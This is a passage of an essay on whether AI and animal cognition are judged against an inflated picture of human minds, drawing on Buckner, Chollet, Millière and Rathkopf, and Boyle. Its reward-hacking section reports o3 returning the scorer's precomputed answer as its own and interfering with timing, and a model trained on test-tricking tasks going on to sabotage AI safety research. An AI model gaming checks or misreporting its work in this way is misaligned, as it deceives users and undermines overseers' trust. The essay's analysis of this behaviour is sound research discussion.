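Buckner places Povinelli's definition at ms++ largely because of what Povinelli has said about people. In a 2012 paper, the philosopher Shaun Gallagher and Povinelli accept that adults sometimes have to reason about mental states, for example when someone behaves in a puzzling way. But they say that adults don't do this "even most of the time in regard to our everyday relations with others". Usually the direction of a person's eyes or the position of their body already shows what they are likely to do. Buckner also quotes Povinelli's claim that adults approach social situations "in more chimp-like ways than young children". If so, what Povinelli calls theory of mind explains rather little of human social life.

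Povinelli's best defence comes from his exchange with Gallagher in the same paper. If you ask a man at a concert whether his friend can see the jazz quartet, he will glance at the line between the friend's eyes and the stage and answer at once. Povinelli agrees that the man need not think about his friend's experience to do this. But he thinks the man plainly "can (not must)" also represent that his friend is having a visual experience, which may affect what the friend does next, and that this is the ability in dispute.

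This is a good reply, because people who seldom reason about minds may still be good at it when they try. Buckner's notation measures how reliably someone tracks a mental state, whereas Povinelli's concession is about how often people do so. The concession therefore supports Buckner's complaint about scope, but doesn't show that the definition demands more than ordinary people can manage. Buckner himself reports that sceptics have in mind tests they expect children to pass at around the age of five.

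In one of these tests, Atsushi Senju and colleagues gave some infants an ordinary blindfold to wear and others a trick one that they could see through, though it hid their eyes. The infants then watched a film in which a person put on what seemed to be the same kind of blindfold, and a puppet moved or removed a toy. Infants who had worn the ordinary kind looked first at the toy's old place, as if they expected the person to search there. Those who had worn the trick kind looked at random. Because the person's eyes are hidden in both cases, Povinelli thinks such a test can show whether infants use their own experience of seeing to work out what someone else sees. He criticises the design because the puppet removed the toy for one group, when it should have moved it to a new place for both. He also reports that the chimpanzees he and Vonk tested could not do such a task.

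Gallagher doubts that even a well-designed version of the test would reveal a grasp of mental states, because infants might learn from wearing a blindfold what people can do while wearing one, without thinking about anyone's inner experience. But if infants can pass and Povinelli requires nothing more, then ordinary people easily meet his standard. His written definition seems to require more, since it mentions reasoning across very different situations. Experiments are needed to find out how well ordinary adults do that.

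Povinelli may also have conceded too much. *What are they all doing in that restaurant?* describes someone chatting with an old friend in a pub. She does little or no reasoning about her friend's mental states, but she always understands the friend's words in psychological terms and can think harder about what the friend feels whenever she wants to. On this view, people always understand one another as having minds, but with varying effort. The ability Povinelli describes would then play a much larger part in everyday life. But the argument relies on what seems obvious about our own minds, and Buckner warns against trusting that kind of evidence.

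Povinelli has since made the opposite complaint. Barker and Povinelli (2019), in *Anthropomorphomania*, argue that researchers since Darwin have assumed that any human ability must exist to some degree in other animals. They say this belief limits which experiments scientists try and muddles their interpretation of the results. This objection counts against de Waal's default more than against Buckner, who doesn't ask anyone to assume that animals share our capacities and can accept that an animal may fail a fair test.

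### Hume's dictum

As a remedy, Buckner takes a rule from David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Hume wrote that philosophers should give the same explanation for a mental operation in people and in animals when both share it. He complained that their explanations usually required thought too refined for animals and even for "children and the common people in our own species". Buckner calls the rule Hume's dictum and turns it into a test for competence criteria, which define what a creature must be able to do to count as having a capacity. He divides the dictum into three parts.

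Hume's rule applies to operations that humans and animals share, but whether chimpanzees share our theory of mind is in dispute. Buckner therefore applies the rule wherever a reasonable definition of the term could cover both humans and animals. Researchers may broadly agree that theory of mind lets those who have it predict or explain what others do, that humans are especially good at it, that autistic people typically have difficulty with it, and that it works by representing mental states. They can define the term in different ways within those limits, but a definition that breaks them clearly misuses it.

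The criteria must apply fairly to humans and animals. Tests should not use spoken questions unless speech is part of the capacity being tested, and the animals' upbringing and experience should be as similar as possible to those of the people they are compared with. Researchers should also treat what people say about their own thinking as behaviour that may mislead, and be as sceptical of it as they are of the animals' behaviour.

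*Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, a study that Buckner co-wrote, applies this to the false-belief test. The clearest versions of the test need language, and it examines beliefs, whereas the dispute about animals is mainly over whether they understand seeing. The study turns instead to the psychologist Andrew Whiten's proposal to look for an "intervening variable", a single internal state that combines many cues. An animal that responds to four cues in five ways would need 20 separate links to connect each cue to each response. If all four cues feed one state that guides all five responses, it needs only nine. Evidence for such a state doesn't depend on how closely the animal resembles a person.

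**Children and ordinary adults.** The bar must be low enough for children and typical adults to meet. This requirement rules out ms++, but "children" doesn't specify an age. Six-month-old infants can hardly represent anyone's mental states, so a bar they meet would almost certainly admit many animals, while no animal could match the skill people have at twenty. Even the age at which children pass the false-belief test varies with upbringing and culture. Researchers often study memory of personal events by asking whether someone "remembers" an event or just "knows" that it happened, and answers don't become stable until late adolescence.

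Buckner thinks the right age of child to compare with animals depends on the capacity. As a rule of thumb, he suggests choosing children who have not yet had a kind of learning that would be hard to give an animal. The older the child, the more likely that a better score comes from teaching and practice than from a uniquely human mechanism. Povinelli and Timothy Eddy found in 1996 that their chimpanzees failed a range of theory-of-mind tasks. Another team reported in 2008 that its chimpanzees passed some of these tasks, and suggested that they did better because they had spent more time working with people.

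The rule of thumb is less helpful for a language model, which is trained on far more text than any child or adult has read. With apes, the difficulty is giving them enough exposure to human culture, whereas with a model it is finding a person who has had comparable exposure to text. Choosing a younger child only widens the gap.

### How the dictum fits with Morgan's canon

Hume's dictum guards against denying animals too much, so it may seem to conflict with Morgan's canon, which guards against crediting them with abilities too easily. They do conflict if the canon is read strongly, as requiring researchers to assume a lower process whenever an experiment fails to establish a higher one. Such an experiment may have failed only because its criteria were too demanding.

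Buckner adopts a more moderate reading, on which researchers should stay undecided when both explanations fit the results. They can then use the two rules at different stages, Hume's dictum to help decide what an animal would have to do and Morgan's canon to help judge whether it has done it. Morgan might have agreed, since he wrote in 1930 that to interpret animal behaviour people must learn to see their own minds at levels well below "one's top-level of reflective self-consciousness".

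The dictum allows criteria that humans meet and animals fail. Buckner accepts that ms+ can be defensible, especially for terms from human psychology, and says that whether it is a mistake in a given case is partly an empirical question. He does not object to studying exceptional human abilities if researchers label them separately, as the plus signs do. In his later work, he grants that a human-level criterion may be unavoidable where a trait is unique to humans among animals, as is probably true of language with a recursive grammar, which lets speakers put phrases inside phrases without a fixed limit.

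### How the charge differs from anthropodenial

In *The Anthropocentric Bias in Animal Cognition*, Scotto (2024) treats the two charges as complementary. She describes anthropodenial as applying Morgan's canon only to animals, and anthropofabulation as assuming that humans have idealised mental capacities. A scientist may make either mistake without the other. One with a realistic view of people may still refuse to credit Georgia the chimpanzee with a plan, even though they would credit a child who did the same thing with one. Another may apply a single definition of planning to everybody but make it so demanding that neither Georgia nor the child could meet it.

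The charges also call for different evidence. De Waal had to show that apes resemble us, and he relied on our shared ancestry to do it. Buckner needs evidence about people, which psychology experiments can provide without animals. If a definition demands something that typical adults can't do, it is a poor definition of a human capacity, whatever we compare people with. Buckner's argument can therefore extend to machines, unlike de Waal's, but it can only remove a reason for denying that a machine has some capacity, not give a reason to think that it does.

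### Neural networks as an unflattering mirror

Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, extended this idea to deep neural networks, which pass information through many layers of simple connected units. Critics had given four reasons for thinking these networks work quite differently from human minds. The networks need enormous amounts of data. They make strange errors on "adversarial" images, which are designed to fool them. Nobody can see how they reach their decisions. They also engage in what researchers call reward hacking, exploiting the reward they receive in training instead of solving the problem.

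Buckner argues that these comparisons set the networks against an inflated picture of people. He says that people learn from more examples than we commonly assume, that the networks' answers to adversarial images may be less alien than they look, and that people understand their own decisions poorly. He proposes that we think of a network less as a black box than as a mirror that shows us our own faults. He doesn't claim to have shown that networks and people think alike. He also sets aside language and whether networks can grasp causes or apply what they have learned to very different tasks.

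### Reward hacking in people and machines

Reward hacking arises in reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out actions and a signal chosen by its programmers scores the results. For a board game, the signal can be winning. Other goals are harder to express. Programmers who wanted a simulated two-legged cheetah to run rewarded it for moving forward, and one network learned to fall over and move along on its back by flailing its legs. Researchers at OpenAI trained a network on a boat-racing game called *CoastRunners*. It learned to score indefinitely by turning in tight circles and collecting the same bonus items each time they reappeared, and it never finished the race. Critics take such cases to show that networks lack common sense and have no real understanding of what they are doing.

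Buckner replies that people do the same in badly designed environments, and that the clearest evidence comes from video games. Players look for the quickest way to gain points or money, share what they find on message boards, and may repeat a trick for days. In *Fallout 4*, they can earn a little experience by building a copper statue of a baseball player and taking it apart again. Some have kept this up for twelve hours, until statues filled a whole abandoned town. Nobody concludes that these players have misunderstood the game or are incapable of real learning, though from outside their behaviour looks as pathological as the circling boat. Instead, the designers change the rewards, sometimes dozens of times before the balance is right.

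His other examples come from ordinary life. Sweetness was once a sign that food contained energy, but people can now buy unlimited pure sugar, or sweeteners with almost no energy. Similarly, schools use grade averages to measure learning and universities use citation counts to measure research, and students and academics then pursue the numbers at the expense of learning and research. Where people do avoid such problems, Buckner credits natural selection, which shaped human bodies and brains over millions of lives. He suggests giving networks a wider range of signals, such as fatigue, surprise or embarrassment, so that they don't rely entirely on a single score.

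The *Fallout* player knows that the designers didn't intend a town full of statues, and builds them anyway. The boat had no such knowledge, because its training rewarded points and gave it no information that the purpose was to finish a race. Buckner has therefore shown that exploiting a reward isn't proof of misunderstanding, since someone who understands the task may do it too, but he hasn't shown that the boat understood anything. People who eat too much sugar are perhaps a better match for the boat, because their behaviour follows a signal that no longer serves its original purpose, though most of them could also explain what has gone wrong.

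Language models have since produced cases that more closely resemble the *Fallout* player. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests AI models, described what OpenAI's o3 did when asked to make code faster. The model found the answer the scoring software had already worked out, returned it as its own, and interfered with the timing. When METR asked o3 after it had cheated on a task whether this was what the user intended, it answered no ten times out of ten. A model may be able to answer that question without having considered it while it worked. Even so, the critics' explanation that networks hack rewards because they don't grasp the task fits this case much less well than it fits the boat.

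The comparison with gamers fails in another respect. A *Fallout* player deceives nobody, whereas o3 gave a false result to someone who wanted a working program, more like an employee who falsifies a sales figure. Buckner's examples allow for this comparison too, since organisations also chase their targets at the expense of the work. But it changes what the behaviour is evidence of, because we usually conclude that such an employee can't be trusted, rather than that they lack understanding.

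An Anthropic experiment suggests that this difference between playing a game and cheating can affect what a model learns. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), researchers trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by tricking the tests. Once the model had learned the tricks, it also began to misbehave in other ways, such as trying to sabotage AI safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that such tricks were acceptable, it still used them, but most of the other misbehaviour did not appear. This result fits Buckner's advice to repair the environment instead of blaming the learner, although the researchers changed what the trick meant and kept the reward the same.

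His examples show that people exploit bad rewards, but not how often a programmer with the same task, the same flawed test and the same chance of getting caught would do what o3 did. People also have reasons to stop that a model may lack, such as boredom or the fear of losing a job. Until someone compares people and models under the same conditions, reward hacking gives little support to critics who call a model's intelligence fake or to defenders who say it behaves no worse than we do.

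## The case for human cognition as the standard

De Waal and Buckner object to how scientists use the human case, but neither proposes abandoning it. Researchers use it in three ways, which arguments for the human standard tend to conflate.

Researchers can use human cognition as a starting point for inquiry. People seem to answer the question about Maxi by thinking about his belief, so a researcher may look for something similar in a language model. Researchers can also use human results to calibrate a test, or establish what a score indicates. The Maxi story is informative about children because the youngest fail it and most older ones pass. Finally, they can use human cognition to rank processes, counting a process as better the more it resembles the human one. Morgan's scale worked this way, and so does dismissing a model's method merely because people don't use it. The arguments for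 the human standard support the first two uses well, but they give very little support to the ranking.

### The one undisputed example

Language models learn from what people have written, and people are the only undisputed case of thinking with language. Researchers need a known case to check whether a test detects such thinking, so they have to try the test on people.

The inference from language to thought also began with people. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* recounts, Descartes held that using words appropriately in endlessly varied circumstances was the only reliable outward sign of thought. Alan Turing later proposed judging machines by whether an interrogator could tell them from a person in a written conversation. Until recently, machines could not hold such a conversation, so the inference was seldom tested. Language models now use words appropriately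 on a vast range of subjects, and people disagree about whether this involves thought. The human example can't settle the question, because people have both fluent language and thought, and one example of two things occurring together doesn't show whether either can occur alone.

The argument also doesn't show which features of human thought are essential. Morgan's imagined chronometer knew of only one timepiece for certain, and wrongly concluded that every clock needs a mainspring. Millière and Rathkopf therefore accept that research on language models has to begin with human abilities, but only as a guide to what to look for, not as requirements for thinking. Their reply doesn't dispute the argument's premises, only how much follows from them. Training on human text is a further reason to look for humanlike processes first, at least where those processes leave traces in writing, but it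 is no reason to rate a model lower if researchers find something else.

### Chollet on the scope of intelligence

Some researchers have hoped to avoid using humans as the standard by measuring intelligence on a universal scale. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter call tests made for people "clearly inappropriate" for a monkey or a learning algorithm, and propose a mathematical measure for any machine. François Chollet rejects this approach in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that a system can be general only relative to some range of tasks, which he calls its scope.

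Chollet starts from the No Free Lunch theorem, under which any two optimisation methods do equally well on average across every possible problem. A method can beat chance on some problems only by doing worse than chance on others. But this average gives every conceivable problem equal weight, and Chollet grants that problems in our universe are not distributed that way. The theorem therefore does not rule out an intelligence suited to every problem we might actually meet.

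Chollet cites evidence that human intelligence is specialised. People who see a few points on a map can quickly find a nearly shortest route through all of them. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest point. They are good at packing flat shapes together, worse at packing solid ones, and almost unable to pack four-dimensional ones. Chollet compares intelligence with physical fitness. Fit people tend to do well at running, swimming and sit-ups, but no amount of fitness would let them function on the surface of Venus.

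If he is right, anyone who measures intelligence has to choose a scope, and Chollet thinks the tasks that matter to people are the only one we can yet assess. Within that scope, he measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Leaving out a weight for how much we value each task, a task contributes roughly

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

Generalisation difficulty reflects how much a system must cope with situations its training did not prepare it for. Priors are the relevant knowledge it starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at an equally difficult task, and both start with priors of 0.2. If one needs experience of 0.2 and the other 0.6, their priors and experience add up to 0.4 and 0.8. Each system's score is divided by its total, so the first scores twice as high.

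Dividing a system's score by its experience keeps developers from achieving a high result just by giving the system more practice. OpenAI's program for the video game *Dota 2* beat top players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, but within days of its public release, players who were not champions found strategies that reliably beat it.

Chollet also designed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet meant the puzzles to require only knowledge people may be born with, about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry.

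Chollet's formula thus uses humans as a reference in the choice of tasks and the knowledge they assume. It doesn't include the steps by which a system learns, so a program that needed fewer examples than a person would score higher however strange its method. Chollet also sees no reason to assume that human efficiency is the upper limit. His argument supports calibrating tests on human tasks, but not ranking processes by their likeness to ours.

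The case for calibration shows that a measure of intelligence needs some scope, but not that the scope must be human, and Chollet himself calls the value of any scope subjective. He also observes that people overlook complex, adaptable behaviour such as an octopus's camouflage because they can't relate to it. A test confined to human tasks has a similar flaw, since it would not count a system's skill at finding longest routes or handling four-dimensional shapes. A low score on such a test shows that a system is bad at learning what people can learn, which is well worth knowing, but it doesn't show that the system lacks intelligence.

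### Potemkin understanding

Chollet pointed out that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have a general ability to learn. A chess program may have no such ability, because its programmers did the thinking. Skill at chess is therefore good evidence of intelligence in a person but not in a program. In *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, Mitchell (2023) extended the point to the professional exams that GPT-4 had recently passed. When people pass these exams, we assume that they haven't memorised huge numbers of similar questions and can apply what they know to new ones. She argued that neither assumption was yet safe for AI.

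Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, turned this thought into a formal argument:

1. An interpretation of a concept, such as "haiku", is a function *f* that labels every relevant example as valid or invalid. One interpretation, *f*\*, is correct.
2. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, which are predictable. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will get every haiku wrong in the same way.
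3. A few well-chosen questions can therefore expose every human misunderstanding. The paper calls such a set of questions a keystone. If a person's *f* agrees with *f*\* on the whole keystone, then *f* = *f*\*.
4. A language model may have interpretations that no person has. Its *f* may then agree with *f*\* on the keystone and differ elsewhere.

The paper calls this last case Potemkin understanding, after the villages supposedly built as façades. It concludes that tests made for people are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do.

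That conclusion is stronger than the formal result, which is that the tests are valid *if* people and models have the same possible interpretations. Suppose a model accepts any poem about frogs as a haiku. No person makes this mistake, but a test that includes a long poem about frogs will expose it. For a test to be valid, every misunderstanding a model might have must lead to at least one wrong answer. If models misunderstood things only in the ways people do, a test that works on people would meet this condition, but researchers could also meet it by studying how models go wrong and adding questions accordingly. The argument is therefore about how to calibrate tests, and it gives no reason to think that a humanlike way of getting the answer right is better than another.

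To see whether such gaps occur, the team asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. When they then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time both at producing an example under set constraints and at editing one. They misjudged whether something was an example of the concept about 28% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing (a scaled error rate of 0.55, where 1 means guessing). In one case GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then, when asked, said they didn't rhyme.

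The paper describes this combination as "irreconcilable with any answer that a human would give", but it compares models with people only informally, through examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the paper should have tested people on the same tasks. The reply's author still suspects people would do better than the models.

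Students do sometimes fail in this way. Asghari's *Surprises from mathematics education research* reviews a 2004 study in which Edwards and Ward interviewed eight students of abstract algebra. Ward, a mathematician, lost a bet that the students would have less trouble with definitions of terms that carry few everyday associations. Students had the written definition of a new way to multiply sets in front of them, but replaced it with something familiar, such as merging the two sets or the school routine for multiplying out brackets. The parallel isn't exact, since reading a definition shows less understanding than being able to state one. The students' mistakes also followed a recognisable pattern, as assumed in the formal argument. But the study gives no error rates, and Buckner's warning about flattering pictures of people applies to any claim about what no human would do.

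There is some direct evidence that people and models make different kinds of mistakes. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) compared the rules that people and models gave for puzzles similar to ARC. About 17% of the models' rules were correct but not what the puzzle's designer intended, against 5% of people's. The models' unintended rules also referred to objects much less often than their intended ones, whereas people's did not. This supports the premise that a test calibrated on human mistakes may miss some of a model's.

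Newer models can still solve a problem yet fail to use the solution in other ways. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, took puzzles from the first version of ARC, which the best models had almost mastered, and asked five models from early 2026 to use each rule in five more ways. The models had to write a program for the rule, tell valid examples from invalid ones, create an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an answer. They gave the right grid for 63–89% of the puzzles but succeeded at all five further tasks for only 21–58%. On 50 newly written puzzles, they succeeded at all five for only 1–8%.

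Some of this drop comes simply from requiring success on every task. A model that succeeded at each of five independent tasks 90% of the time would succeed at all five only 59% of the time. The team also mostly ran the models at low reasoning effort, which may have hidden some of their competence. When a model had written a correct program but got another task wrong, the wrong answer agreed with its program only about a fifth of the time. This figure doesn't measure how often models slip, because a wrong answer can hardly agree with a correct program. The team checked that at least one person could find the right grid for each new puzzle, but didn't check whether anyone could do the other five tasks.

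Mancoridis and colleagues also took inconsistency as a sign of poor understanding. They asked models to produce examples and then judge them. On the scale where 1 means guessing, the models' self-inconsistency scores ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o. But consistency doesn't prove understanding, because someone can apply a wrong rule consistently, such as always giving a haiku's middle line eight syllables. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) found that the more self-consistent of ten models reproduced more of a set of medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes about it.

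### Words for what people do

Psychological vocabulary developed to describe people, so some of its terms may name specifically human capacities. "Theory of mind" may work like "breaststroke", which names a human way of swimming. Povinelli's criteria come close to this view. On this view, a machine that lacked the human capacity would lack theory of mind, whatever else it could do, and saying so would not be biased.

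Millière and Rathkopf reply that some definitions of this kind turn an empirical question into a logical one. If a competence by definition requires a particular physical make-up, such as neurons, a silicon computer can't have it, whatever experiments show. They recommend comparing algorithms, the steps a system takes from problem to answer, rather than the hardware that runs them.

This is a good answer to definitions that mention neurons, but a term could instead refer to an algorithm that humans use. It would then still be an open question whether a model goes through the same steps as a child who answers the question about Maxi, and experiments like the one with Anna's cup could help answer it. Such a narrow term may be useful for explaining how people think.

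Someone who defines "understanding" as the human process may be right that a model does something else. But that doesn't make the model's process inferior, just as a fish isn't a poor swimmer because it doesn't swim breaststroke. To judge the process inferior, they need evidence about what the model can and can't do.

### Whether the comparison demeans people

De Waal and Buckner both want people to take a humbler view of their own minds, but this humility can go too far. When someone answers doubts about a language model by saying that people are only pattern matchers too, the comparison may lower our view of people more than it raises our view of the model. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* uses the term mechanomorphism for attributing machine-like properties to things that aren't machines, and argues that people who find human traits in machines may come to think of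 one another as machines.

The objection to describing people as pattern matchers is partly moral. If hospital managers come to see a nurse's judgement as prediction from past cases, they may find her easier to replace and feel less obliged to listen to her reasons. But these effects wouldn't make the description inaccurate. Calling someone a pattern matcher is also insulting only if matching patterns is lowly, so it is circular to use the insult as a reason to rank human processes higher.

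A better version of the objection is that the description demeans people by leaving out facts such as that they can suffer and are accountable for what they do. This avoids the circular reasoning, but it is a reason to describe people more fully, not to think less of machines. Buckner's examples also don't imply that people are only pattern matchers. The *Fallout* player who builds a town full of statues is exploiting a reward, but also knows what the game is for.

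The objection is also scientific, and the scientific version is harder to answer. "Pattern matching" is loose enough to cover almost anything a brain or a neural network does. If one student works through a proof and another recalls it from a textbook, both match patterns in some sense, but the term does not capture the difference their teacher most wants to know about. Buckner found the same fault in "behaviour-reading", which can explain nearly any result after the fact.

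Researchers who underrate people will also miscalibrate their tests, in the opposite direction from anthropofabulation. If they assume that people answer by association, they will count a model that does so as humanlike, even on tasks where most people reason step by step. It is hard to say which mistake is now more common, because that depends on how much of human thinking is association, and introspection is doubtful evidence of that.

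## The case for judging machines in their own terms

If flattering and belittling views of human cognition both distort tests of AI, one response is to rely less on comparison with people. Millière and Rathkopf propose judging a language model by what its own computations can do. They don't want to replace anthropocentrism with anthropomorphism, and they quote Sober's remark that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism". They object that researchers accept that a person can pass a test without the ability it is meant to measure, or fail it despite having that ability, but allow only the first possibility for language models.

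A model can pass a test without having the competence being tested, or fail despite having it. When a model does well, researchers ask whether it had memorised the answers, but when it does badly, they often conclude that it lacks the competence. Researchers are right to ask about memorisation, because the training text may contain the test, but that doesn't make the model's failures reliable evidence of incompetence.

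### Auxiliary oversight

Millière and Rathkopf use the term auxiliary oversight for the tendency to assume that a model's failure on a test always shows that it lacks the competence being tested. The failure may instead come from an auxiliary factor, something outside that competence. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, describe an example from research on dogs. An experimenter hid a treat in a container, moved the container out of sight, left the treat there and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the treat, and researchers concluded that they couldn't keep track of hidden objects. Later work showed that the container had distracted the dogs, which tracked it instead of the treat. Other tests now suggest that dogs can keep track of hidden objects.

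Millière and Rathkopf distinguish three kinds of auxiliary factor in language models. One, the auxiliary task demand, is something a test requires that lowers performance but isn't part of the competence being tested. For example, a test may require a model to say which of two sentences is grammatical, when the model already assigns the grammatical one a higher probability. Voudouris and colleagues give an example from arithmetic. Language models read text in chunks called tokens, which often contain several digits. Splitting 1234567 into threes from the left gives 123, 456 and 7, which don't line up with the thousands and units of a shorter number. Splitting from the right gives 1, 234 and 567, which do, and this change can greatly improve a model's addition.

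A test-time computational bottleneck is a limit on how much computation a model can do while it answers. Huginn-0125, an experimental model, can refine its internal state many times before it produces a word. Researchers gave it a sentence about someone who makes lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, but needs larger jars because something is too big. After a few rounds of refinement, the model ranked "jars" above "glow sticks" as the thing that was too big. After more rounds, it ranked "glow sticks" higher.

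Mechanistic interference occurs when a network has a mechanism that can solve a problem but another process disrupts that mechanism. After one small network had learned a general method for doing sums, the sums it had memorised continued to cause errors on new ones.

These distinctions could be used to excuse any failure, so researchers need a way to tell an auxiliary factor from a missing competence. Millière and Rathkopf would check whether the failure originates in the parts of the model that produce its successes or somewhere else, which usually means examining the model's internal computations. Experimenters can also test an excuse without examining those computations. If a model fails to add long numbers only because of how it splits them, splitting them differently should help, but explaining addition at greater length should not.

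Competence also assumes ideal conditions, which are harder to specify. A prompt with worked examples may clear up a confusing instruction or teach the model something it couldn't do before. Pen and paper let a student show what she already knows, whereas a tutor who dictates each step supplies the competence himself. Help for a model can fall anywhere between these, and Millière and Rathkopf give no general rule for how much to allow.

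### Mechanistic chauvinism

Unlike auxiliary oversight, which concerns failures, mechanistic chauvinism affects how researchers interpret success. A mechanistic chauvinist accepts that a model performs at least as well as people, but takes any substantial difference of its method from theirs as evidence that the method isn't general and the competence isn't real. Millière and Rathkopf summarize this attitude as the belief that "all cognitive kinds are *human* cognitive kinds".

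They acknowledge that mechanistic chauvinism resembles Buckner's anthropofabulation, since both set standards that no machine could meet. But anthropofabulation concerns how researchers define a capacity and how well they think people perform, whereas mechanistic chauvinism concerns the process behind the performance. Someone could have a realistic view of how well adults answer questions like the one about Maxi, agree that a model answers them equally well, and still dismiss the model because it doesn't imagine itself in Maxi's place.

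Millière and Rathkopf would judge a system by how general and flexible its computations are, not by how human-like they are. They imagine a model that adds by looking up sums in a giant table, and another that has learned a general method of addition that no person uses. The first model isn't competent at addition, because it can't do a sum that is missing from its table. The second is competent despite its strange method, and might even add better than people do.

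The contrast is less simple if the table is complete. A table of every sum of two numbers from 0 to 999 needs a million entries, which a computer can easily store. Within that range it never makes a mistake, so its answers are identical to those of a general method. Such a table is competent at adding numbers below 1,000 by Millière and Rathkopf's definition, but it fails at 1,000 + 1. Extending it to every pair of numbers of up to 20 digits would take 10⁴⁰ entries, whereas the method children learn at school needs only the sums of single digits and a rule for carrying.

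Calling a method general makes a claim about cases outside the test, and the claim is incomplete until someone specifies which cases it covers. *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior* (2025) similarly defines generalisation as a program's average performance over a space of possible inputs. It also mentions "Blockhead", the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that holds a conversation by looking up stored replies. An observer who learned how Blockhead worked might change their mind about how it would do on other tasks, even though its conversation had not changed.

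### Boyle on natural kinds

Millière and Rathkopf take from the philosopher Alexandria Boyle the view that human abilities should guide the search but not set its conditions. In *Disagreement & classification in comparative cognitive science* (2023), Boyle tries to explain why disputes over non-human minds so often stall even when both sides accept the same evidence.

One of her examples is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Commentators agreed that no human player would have made its 37th move in the second game, and many called the move creative. AlphaGo chooses moves by building a tree of possible continuations and picking the one with the highest expected value, which is something like a person imagining how events might unfold. Sceptics and optimists agree on what AlphaGo does but disagree about whether it is creative. Sceptics say it lacks the broad understanding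 that creativity requires, because it can't use this ability even on a slight variant of Go. Optimists answer that creativity may be confined to one domain.

Boyle suggests treating "Is AlphaGo creative?" as a question about natural kinds, which are categories that reflect real structure in the world rather than human convention. She follows the philosopher P. D. Magnus, who holds that a category is a natural kind in a scientific domain if no other category would support equally good predictions and explanations there. A domain is a collection of objects and phenomena, such as living things or the human body. The question is then whether AlphaGo's capacity and the human one belong to a shared category that some science needs for its predictions and explanations.

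A search for such a category starts with an investigative kind, a group of things that researchers provisionally assume belong together for some underlying reason. "Polar bear" began this way, as a label for the big white bears of the Arctic. Geneticists later classified bears by descent and interbreeding, while ecologists classified them by their place in an ecosystem. The bears of Alaska's ABC islands descend from both polar and brown bears, can breed with either, and are brown. Boyle says they are polar bears in genetics but not in ecology. Neither classification is mistaken, and both include the white bears that prompted the search.

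Human capacities can guide a search without setting its conditions. Any category that deserves the name "theory of mind" has to include the human cases, or researchers have changed the subject. But it need not require every feature of those cases, just as the geneticists' category doesn't require a white coat.

The search can also change how researchers see the human case. Psychologists have long asked whether animals have insight, the sudden solution of a problem after an impasse. Robert Epstein explained apparent insight in pigeons by association, then applied the same approach to people in a classic test of insight. Others have proposed that the human "aha!" is only a feeling that comes when thinking suddenly gets easier. If researchers had required pigeons to show insight as it is usually understood in humans, they would have faulted the pigeons for lacking something that people may not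 have either.

Researchers' interests determine which domain a question belongs to. Rats will free a trapped companion from a cage, sometimes to their own disadvantage, and researchers disagree over whether this is empathy. Someone who wants to treat disorders of human empathy needs a category of empathy based on shared biology. A researcher studying how similar pressures produce similar minds in unrelated species needs one that doesn't depend on ancestry. The two may rightly give different answers about whether rats have empathy. Similarly, an engineer who wants to predict what a language model will do in new conversations may need a broader category of theory of mind than a psychologist who wants to use the model to study children.

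Buckner also let a researcher's aims influence the choice of definition. Boyle adds that, once researchers have chosen a domain to suit their aims, which categories work in it depends on the facts. Biology needs the category of cuttlefish, and would need it even if nobody had ever studied one.

### Humans as one comparison among many

Voudouris and colleagues would consider people alongside many other systems. They defend the "cognition thesis", that cognition can arise in systems with very different structures if their parts are arranged in the right way. Psychologists first looked for cognition in primates, birds and dolphins, then in bees and octopuses, and lately in bacteria, plants and slime moulds. Voudouris and colleagues call humans the archetypal cognitive system, but they want AI research to look for differences as well as similarities among machines, people and other animals.

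Animal research also shows the risk of crediting a system with too much. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s, was responding to cues his owner gave unknowingly. Voudouris and colleagues compare him with image-recognition networks that rely on texture and fail when someone alters a picture in ways people can't see. They call this recognition "brittle, non-human-like", which combines two separate complaints, since a network that relied on texture and never failed would be just as unlike us. Brittleness is a fault in any system that has to recognise objects, but being unlike a person is a fault only if the aim was to build or explain something humanlike.

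### New words for machines

Some researchers think the vocabulary used for AI itself encourages comparison with people. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed 158,847 abstracts of computer science papers from 2023 and 2024. They counted an abstract as anthropomorphic if a language model judged that, in at least one sentence, "he" or "she" would fit better than "it" in place of the system's name. The share of anthropomorphic abstracts rose from 34% to 40% over the two years, and from just over 40% to 48% among papers that mentioned language models. These figures measure wording rather than researchers' beliefs, but Ibrahim and Cheng argue that the wording goes with assumptions that narrow research, such as that a model should reason in words because people seem to. Some experimental models do better when they pass their internal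 states from one step to the next without turning them into words.

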